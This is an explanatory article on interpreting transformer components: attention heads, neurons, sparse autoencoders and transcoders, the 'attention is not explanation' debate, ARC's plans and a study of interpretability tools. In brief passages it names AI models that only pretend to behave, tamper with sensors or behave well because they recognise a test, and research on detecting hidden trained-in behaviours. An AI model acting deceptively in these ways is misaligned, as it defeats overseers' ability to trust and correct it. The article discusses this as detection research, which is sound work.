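# Explaining the internal components of neural networks

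## The parts of a transformer and what it means to explain one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work tries to explain the output itself, such as why an image classifier answered "dog" or why a language model continued a sentence with one word rather than another. Some researchers instead try to explain what a part of the network does, such as a single neuron. A *component* is any part of a network with an identifiable output, and a *unit* is a component whose output is a single number. The *target* of an explanation is the quantity it has to account for, which can be the network's output or a quantity inside the network.

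Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in order. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, and a final matrix turns the last position's vector into a number for each token in the vocabulary.

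*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and adds its result back in. Because the stream does no processing of its own, the final vector can be split into a sum of contributions, one per component. This is a large part of why transformers are well suited to being studied piece by piece.

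Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. Modern models rescale the stream to a standard size before each block, a step called layer normalization.

### Attention heads

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much information moves to each position from each other position, and the values contain that information.

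The *attention score* for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at the reading position and the key at the position it might read from, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, explains the division. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so a large d would produce very large scores and training would stall. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

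The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues fold the output matrix into the values beforehand, so the *head output* is a weighted average of the transformed value vectors.

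A small case shows the arithmetic. Take the text "dogs often sleep", one token per word, and suppose that at "sleep" a head has scores of 2 for "dogs", 1 for "often" and 0 for "sleep" itself. The exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and their sum is 11.107. Dividing gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now let the value vectors be (1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 2) for "often" and (0, 10) for "sleep". The head output is

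0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (0, 10) ≈ (0.665, 1.390).

"Sleep" has by far the smallest weight but contributes the most, at 0.90 compared with 0.665 from "dogs" and 0.49 from "often". This can happen because attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues warn. The weights also depend on one another. If the score for "sleep" rose from 0 to 2, the weight on "dogs" would fall from 0.665 to 0.422, even though the score for "dogs" had not changed. The explanation for a high score can therefore differ from the explanation for a high weight.

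Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts. The query and key matrices act together as a single matrix that determines where the head reads (the *QK part*), and the value and output matrices act together as another that determines what it passes on (the *OV part*). They also show that the combined output of the heads in a block is the sum of their separate outputs. This is hard to see in the original description of the transformer, which joins the heads' results end to end before one large multiplication, but the two procedures give the same numbers. This equivalence makes it easier to describe the output of a single head.

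A model that learns to predict the next token must not be able to read that token during training, so a fixed rule, the *attention mask*, stops each position from reading later ones. The program replaces the scores for later positions with minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. In the example, the position at "often" cannot read "sleep"; if the scores for "dogs" and "often" were again 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.731 and 0.269. The mask depends only on position and is the same for every text of a given length. The *attention pattern*, the full table of weights after the softmax, differs from text to text and is the part that needs explaining.

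The meanings of "mask" and "score" vary between papers. *ATMAN* (2023), which presents a method for explaining transformer predictions, uses "causal attention mask" for the fixed rule. But Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, use "attention masks" for computed maps of which parts of an input matter, and *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) describes attention itself as producing a mask of weights between 0 and 1. A 2025 article in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses "score" for the number before the softmax, whereas Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use "attention score" for the weight after the softmax, which multiplies what a head reads.

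### Neurons and learned features

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Its first matrix computes a list of numbers from the residual stream, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function then transforms each number separately, and a second matrix turns the results into a vector that the block adds to the stream. A *neuron* is one of the numbers after the nonlinear function, and its value on a given token is its *activation*. The second matrix gives each neuron a fixed direction in the stream, and the neuron's activation sets how much of that direction the block adds.

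The simplest common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). An input of 2 stays 2, an input of −3 becomes 0, and a neuron at 0 adds nothing to the stream. Many recent models, including those of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, have gated neurons instead. In the notation of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a gated neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and an "up" value u, and its activation is σ(g) × u, where σ is a nonlinear function. The activation can be negative, in which case the block subtracts the neuron's direction from the stream. The paper therefore counts each neuron as two, one per sign. Activations are also exactly zero much less often than with ReLU, which makes it harder to say when a neuron is off.

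Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. This property, called polysemanticity, makes individual neurons hard to explain. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. If that is right, the better unit to explain is a *feature*, a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons, or of dimensions of the residual stream) that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can describe.

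A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. They record the activations at one place in the model over a large body of text, then train the SAE to reproduce each recorded vector after passing it through a much wider layer. A penalty during training keeps most of that layer at zero on any one input. The units of the wide layer are the features. Because an SAE reconstructs its own input, it breaks down what is present at one point in the model but doesn't explain how the model got from one point to the next.

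Transcoders are meant to fill that gap. A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's *output*. Dunefsky and colleagues write its features as z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and its output as W_dec z + b_dec, and train it to minimise the squared error against the real MLP plus a penalty on the size of z. Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. They tried to interpret 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses a separate transcoder for each layer, with 163,840 features each. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead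 trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When their largest one replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. That is impressive for a substitute, but the outputs still differ often enough that an explanation of the transcoder may not be an explanation of the model.

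Researchers now question whether the substitute is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both align with a single neuron. In the later layers of most of these transcoders, such features account for about half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs. Transcoders still did better on very specific concepts. For word pairs, the best-matching transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. For now, both neurons and features are reasonable things to explain.

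### What counts as an explanation

Here, an explanation of a component is an account that lets one predict a stated quantity over a stated set of inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a version of this definition for units, in which the explanation should be a "human-interpretable approximation" of the function from the input to the unit's activation. It has to be human-interpretable because the network's own weights predict every activation perfectly but don't help anyone understand the unit. Anyone using the definition must specify a target, a set of inputs and a standard of success.

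An explanation of a unit usually targets its activation. A head has several possible targets, such as its attention pattern and its output, and the correct explanation depends on which one is chosen. In the "dogs often sleep" example, saying that the head reads mostly from "dogs" is correct about the attention pattern but misleading about the output, to which "sleep" contributes the most.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show why the other two blanks matter. A neuron activates only on pictures of pets. The *probing dataset*, the set of inputs used to test an explanation, has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit a description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description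 and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same precision. Only IoU ranks "pet", the correct label, above both. But if we remove the bear, the monkey and the flamingo from the dataset, "animal" gets a perfect score on all three measures, because no counterexamples remain.

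Explanations need to be held to a standard they can fail. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. When they analyzed the scans with the usual statistics, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions.

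Researchers can test the same description in different ways. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test was to use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the simulated values into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain a whole activation vector on one input rather than a neuron. An explanation succeeds if a second model can rebuild the vector from the text.

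Describing when a unit is active does not explain how the network computes its activation. Two networks might each have a unit that is active on every Polish surname in a test set, one because it has memorised the names and the other because it detects the ending "-ski". An invented surname ending in "-ski" would activate only the second. Dunefsky and colleagues raise a related worry about evidence from single inputs. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that an early feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. On other sentences, an English-surname feature might do the same, or the Polish one might be active without having that effect.

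Transcoders allow a more general answer. At a single token, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to compute how much each token in the vocabulary would directly add to one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could guess from the weights alone that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

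What a unit adds to the residual stream is another thing to explain. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

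## Why explaining the output may not be enough

People mostly care about the parts of a network because of what the whole network does, so explaining a head or a neuron instead of the output needs a reason. The usual reason is that an explanation of the output may take as given a choice inside the network that most of the computation went into making. Such an explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the person asking wanted to know.

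### Attribution graphs take the attention pattern as given

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues used their cross-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which diagram how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. The nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the likeliest output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The strength of an edge is summed over every linear path between two nodes, including paths through attention heads, which extends the calculation that Dunefsky and colleagues used at a single token. The edges into a feature add up to the input of that feature's nonlinear function, so they show how much each earlier feature contributed.

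This bookkeeping works only if effects are linear, so that doubling a feature's activation doubles its effect. The transcoder handles the MLP blocks, because its features replace the nonlinear step. The attention patterns and the rescaling in layer normalization are also nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt, record the attention weights and rescaling factors, and hold them fixed. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is just a weighted sum of value vectors.

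Freezing the attention weights ignores how changes in the residual stream affect the weights themselves, as the "dogs often sleep" example shows. "Dogs" had a score of 2, a weight of 0.665 and a value vector of (1, 0), so it contributed 0.665 to the head output. Suppose we double the residual stream at "dogs", ignoring layer normalization. With frozen weights, the contribution of "dogs" doubles to 1.33 and nothing else changes. In the real head, the key doubles too. This raises the score for "dogs" to 4 and its weight to 0.936, so it contributes 1.87, while the contribution of "sleep" drops from 0.90 to 0.17.

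Even with freezing, the substitute model produces exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on the original prompt, once the error terms are added back. But the graph records only what information moved between positions, which each head's OV part determined. It omits the QK part, which determined where the head read.

The gap appears in one of the paper's own examples, where the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect the graph would not show.

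So the first premise is true of at least one leading method, by design. Freezing attention patterns is a standard way to split the problem in two. Researchers first work out what a model does given its attention patterns, then study the patterns separately, as Elhage and colleagues did with small models. This becomes a problem when researchers never do the second step.

### How much the frozen part can hide

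Anthropic's March 2025 paper reported many cases in which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) repeated the point four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which presented a way to explain attention scores. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the original graph traces the answer back to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

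Neither paper reports how common this is. Ameisen and colleagues say that they focused on case studies in which attention was not central, so the paper's successful graphs are a poor guide to how often the method works. The second premise therefore holds for many prompts, but nobody has measured what share.

Whether the graph omits "what was asked" depends on the question. It fully explains where in the prompt the "B" came from, but explains little about why the model chose B over A and C.

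One could reasonably object that an explanation of the output need not stop at the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues added information about heads to the same graphs, and one could keep going until the graph accounted for everything that affected the answer. This seems right, and it narrows the argument, which gives a reason to explain only the components that an output depends on, as part of explaining that output. Still, someone has to make the attention score a target before any method will account for it, since a graph with frozen attention reproduces the output perfectly without explaining the score.

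### The dispute over attention as explanation

An older dispute was also about attention patterns and is easy to confuse with this one. Many papers in the 2010s showed attention weights as a heat map over the input text, and readers took the highlighted words to be the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that habit in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and builds a vector for each word that also reflects its neighbours. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and the prediction depends on that average. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should give a different prediction.

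Neither held consistently. For the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.37 for movie reviews, and only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes in a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. The rankings agreed much more in simpler networks that process each word on its own, where τ was around 0.65 on both tasks.

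For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained networks directly. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found very different weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace stopped gradients from passing through the attention layer, so their gradient measure shows how the prediction responds to each word *while the attention weights stay fixed*. Attribution graphs make the same simplification. This simplification probably doesn't explain Jain and Wallace's result, though, because they also deleted words one at a time, which lets the weights change, and found similar correlations.

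In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing but objected to the second test. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace broke that link by inserting new weights by hand, separately for every text. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false, and it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result when an average movie review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number.

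Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to train the network with equal attention weights on all words. On a task that separates business news from world news, this lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such tasks cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything, because the network barely needs it.

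They then trained eight copies of the network, changing only the random starting point, to see how much the attention weights would vary. The weights were surprisingly stable on short movie-review sentences. They differed a good deal on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

In one of the remaining two tests, they trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. In the other, they checked whether attention weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple model that sees each word without its context and forced it to combine the words using weights supplied from outside the model. The table gives F1 scores.

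| Task | Original network | Network with equal weights | Simple model, original weights | Simple model, imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia type (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Movie-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Some imitators had quite different weights from the original but predicted just as well, so Jain and Wallace were right that a prediction doesn't determine the attention pattern. However, the imitators' weights could not differ from the original's as much as hand-inserted weights could without changing the predictions. On three of the four tasks, they were also far less useful to the simple model than the original weights, which had evidently captured real information about which words matter.

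Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that both sides were using the wrong tool. Most papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, which input saliency methods are designed to measure. One of these methods, gradient×input, takes the dot product of a word's vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Another removes a word and measures the change in the output. These methods cover the whole path from the input to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step, by which point each vector may already contain information from other words. Attention is also not much easier to use, since computing a gradient takes one line of code.

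Their case is strong for that goal, but it has limits, which they acknowledge. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may drop for reasons unrelated to the missing word. A list of word weights also explains the prediction only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out everything that happens between the words and the prediction.

So far, the question has been why the network made its prediction, with the attention pattern as a candidate explanation. We can also ask why a head attends where it does, which makes the pattern the thing to explain. The two questions can have independent answers. Suppose Jain and Wallace were completely right about the review, and the high weight on "waste" gives no reliable information about why the network judged the review negative. The network still computed that weight from something, and we can ask what.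 Bastings and Filippova likewise call research into the role of attention a "perfectly justified" goal.

The dispute helps to decide when the attention pattern is worth explaining. If a network performs just as well with equal attention weights, its attention patterns can't hold much of the computation, and the second premise fails for that network. But Bastings and Filippova cite work in which equal weights made a machine translation model substantially worse.

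Later researchers mostly stopped debating heat maps and began changing the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this shift towards ablation, in which researchers remove an attention head and measure the effect on performance. An early ablation study tested all 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little.

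### Deciding what to explain

Findings like that one support the strongest objection to explaining components, which is that a component matters only through its effects. If later layers ignore a head, explaining its attention pattern doesn't help explain how the model behaves. There are also too many internal details to explain them all. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a single head in a language model computes 500,500 attention weights. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 heads and so computes about 72 million.

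If we start from the output, we can choose which components to explain by how much each one affects it. But a component's importance then depends on what else is in the network, as Kadem and Zheng point out. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes the output little, while removing both may change it a lot.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has struggled with the same choice. It wants a program to find explanations in a mathematical form that people may not be able to read. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes an early version of the plan, which searches for explanations of a few key behaviours while the model is being trained. Each explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on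 camera because a person will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the camera. ARC hoped that finding such an explanation would take no more computation than training and running the model.

Language models first learn to predict text, which is the longest stage of their training, and are then trained for particular tasks. For the first stage, ARC planned to explain a single quantity, the model's low *loss* (average prediction error), in enough detail that the explanation would also cover behaviours of interest later.

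David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that the search would use its resources well. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two facts. A theory of gravity would explain both better, so a search that rewards better explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which played no part in the model's computation, and never reach the facts that matter for safety.

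Allowing the search to accept some facts without explanation creates the opposite problem. It makes sense to accept that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training data. But if the search can also accept that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave. Matolcsi saw no way to separate the facts that need explaining from those that don't. He was no more hopeful about starting from a detector of catastrophic actions and explaining why it never fires. ARC still recommended his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

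In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments that the group had dropped the idea of choosing which facts to explain. The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, who announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* that August. According to the reply, ARC now wants a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is a quantity the network computes, π is the explanation, and m is the amount of computation spent on the estimate. If the network's weights are random, the estimates should be accurate even when π is empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one π of roughly a trillion parameters that gives accurate answers to typical questions. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may need up to about n extra bits of advice.

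The explanation would then have to make sense of the whole model. Unstructured details would go into the computation m, so π would not have to list them. This removes much of the conflict between explaining outputs and explaining components, since typical questions about a network would presumably include why an attention head attends to particular positions.

ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to include, in the form of regularities in the training data. The proposal in the reply is to include those needed to predict the loss. So the single output quantity still matters, but only for selecting facts about the data.

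The reply also concedes that the new plan looks much more ambitious than the old one. Nobody can yet do anything close to it for a large model. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of GPT-5.6 solving maths problems drawn from a simple distribution. No analysis of the model's internals can predict how often it succeeds, so the only way to find out is to run it. Christiano gives a below 50% chance that good explanations are tractable to find, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. For now, researchers still have to choose components to study one at a time, and the most defensible way to choose them is by their effect on the output.

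### Whether looking inside helps to predict behaviour

If components matter through their effects, information about them should help people predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), and got a discouraging result.

CHIVE starts with behaviour that researchers did not plant. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times. An AI investigator looks for something unexpected in the answers and then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways, to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names evidently caused the error, because it appeared in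 only 1 of 30 answers when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and left the code otherwise identical.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out the cases in between. They also filtered out claims with vague causes, results that did not replicate, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

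A second AI model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it was given only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder with written descriptions of its features. Another was a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector in words. The third was an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about activations.

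The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
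| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more or fewer queries.

The tools affected the answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case where a tool made the answer worse, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The natural language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus thought that Gemma had picked a well-known name. Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would make a difference from 0.56 to 0.32, although that claim was true.

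The tools tended to describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them, and the predicting model already had access to both. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other in only three of the 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked.

This is good evidence against assuming that a readout of a model's internal state will make its behaviour easier to predict. It is weaker evidence against explaining components, because all three tools show what an activation contains but don't trace how earlier components produced it or what later components did with it, as an explanation of a component's computation would. Karvonen and colleagues also ruled out any tool that changes the model's activations, because doing so could come close to simply running the test.

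Anyone with access to the model could explain the behaviours in CHIVE by making a clean edit to the prompt, without looking inside the model. Internal evidence is most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when asking whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. In earlier studies, the same kinds of interpretability tools clearly helped to uncover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Those behaviours often appear in the activations as concepts missing from the prompt, which makes them easy to notice. The causes of natural behaviours are mostly in the prompt itself.

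Anthropic uses such tools to assess its own models before release. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" and checking them with interventions where possible. Their paper does not establish why the tools failed. The activations may contain the causal link in a form that current tools miss, or finding it may require access to the model's weights and circuits.

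## A component treated as a network with its own output

The tools in the CHIVE study described what an activation contained but didn't trace how the model computed it. To study that computation, researchers can ignore everything after the component that interests them and treat the rest as a complete network whose output is the component's output. They can then ask the same questions about the component that they would ask about a full network, such as which inputs raise its output and which earlier parts produce it.

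### Where the smaller network begins and ends

Oikarinen and colleagues write f^{i:j} for layers i to j of a network f, so f_k^{0:l}(x) is the activation of neuron k in layer l on the input x. Explaining the neuron means explaining the function that maps x to f_k^{0:l}(x). They allow a unit to be any function from the network's input to a single number, so k can also stand for a learned feature or a direction in activation space. Their framework leaves out attention heads, whose outputs are not single numbers, but the network can be cut off at a head in the same way. In a language model, one also has to choose a token position. Because of the attention mask, the smaller network that ends at the third token takes only the first three tokens as input.

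The cut doesn't alter the component. Within one pass through the network, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the component has the same value whether or not the later layers run. (When a model writes text, its later layers do influence the next token, but that token is then part of x.)

The notation starts the smaller network at the full network's input, such as the prompt, but the smaller network can also start at a later point. One example is a ReLU neuron in the tenth layer's MLP block. Its activation is exactly ReLU(w·v + b), where v is the vector that enters the block, but the entries of v have no obvious meaning. If the prompt is the input instead, the activation is the result of ten layers of computation, and an explanation such as "active on Polish surnames" has to summarise all of them.

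Upstream features are a compromise. If a sparse autoencoder splits v into features with activations a₁, a₂, … and directions d₁, d₂, …, plus an error e, then the neuron's value before the ReLU is

w·v + b = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + b.

Suppose a feature for Slavic spellings has activation 4 and w·d₁ = 0.5, a feature for place names has activation 2 and w·d₂ = −0.6, the error contributes 0.1, and b is −0.3. The total is 2 − 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. The neuron is active because the spelling feature raises the total more than the place-name feature lowers it. People can understand this explanation, but it doesn't show how the network computed the two features.

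Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the outputs of whole upstream components instead. These outputs add up to the residual stream, so splitting the stream this way needs no autoencoder and leaves no error term. However, each output may mix many concepts.

### Which output of a head to explain

For an attention head, the smaller network can end in at least three places: the attention score, the attention pattern or the head output. The choice between the first two matters partly because, in the pattern, more weight on one position leaves less for the others, as in the "dogs often sleep" example.

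It also matters because softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores. *Logicbreaks* (2024), a paper on how prompts can make language models break rules, gives the one-line proof. Adding c to every score multiplies every exponential by e^c, and this factor cancels:

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^c e^(zᵢ) / (e^c Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

In the example, the head at "sleep" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If an earlier component adds 5 to all three scores, they become 7, 6 and 5, but the weights stay the same. In a correct explanation, this component therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 in the score for "dogs" but for none of the pattern.

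Kamath and colleagues chose to explain the attention score, which they can write exactly as a sum of interactions between pairs of features. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, because the pattern depends on competition between positions. Their method also computes the contributions at the competing positions, but someone has to search them by hand for the ones that mattered.

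In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella proposed a target between the two called *relative attention*, which is a position's score minus the average score at all the other positions. For "dogs" it is 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and it stays 1.5 if every score rises by 5. It is also linear in the scores, so one can divide it among upstream components.

However, relative attention counts all competitors equally, whereas softmax depends mostly on those with high scores. If the score for "sleep" fell from 0 to −10, the relative attention of "dogs" would jump from 1.5 to 6.5, but its attention weight would rise only from 0.665 to 0.731, because "sleep" had little weight to begin with. An explanation of relative attention would therefore assign a lot of credit to a component that lowered the score for "sleep", even though that component barely affected where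 the head attended.

In their later method, ACC++, Franco and colleagues explain the attention weight itself. They list every combination of an upstream component and a direction that the head's QK part reads, and rank the combinations by their estimated effect on the weight. They then remove the combinations one at a time, recomputing the weight each time, until it drops below a threshold. The removed combinations are the explanation, and they repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that appear in it.

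Franco and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The average number of connections in the resulting graphs fell from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. They also made the candidates finer-grained, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from the new target.

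### Reusing tools made for the network's output

Many explanation methods need only a computation that ends in a number, so they can explain a hidden neuron's activation as well as a network's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) did both for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. It estimates how much a hidden neuron contributed to a class such as "Labrador retriever" by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. To explain a later hidden neuron, it replaces the class score with that neuron's activation, b, and estimates the contribution of an earlier neuron with activation a as a × ∂b/∂a. The article's interactive diagrams let a reader see that a detector for floppy ears supported the label, and then look up which earlier detectors supported the floppy-ear detector.

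A method's weaknesses carry over as well. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can mislead when a quantity has levelled off. The gradient of an attention weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p). If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one token, the gradient is about 0.001, so almost nothing seems to affect where the head attends. Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method originally developed to explain the outputs of whole networks. It adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so it includes the part of the path where the weight was still rising.

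*Causal scrubbing*, a method that Redwood Research published in December 2022, tests a proposed explanation of a network. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what each represents. The procedure then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference, and checks whether a chosen measure stays the same.

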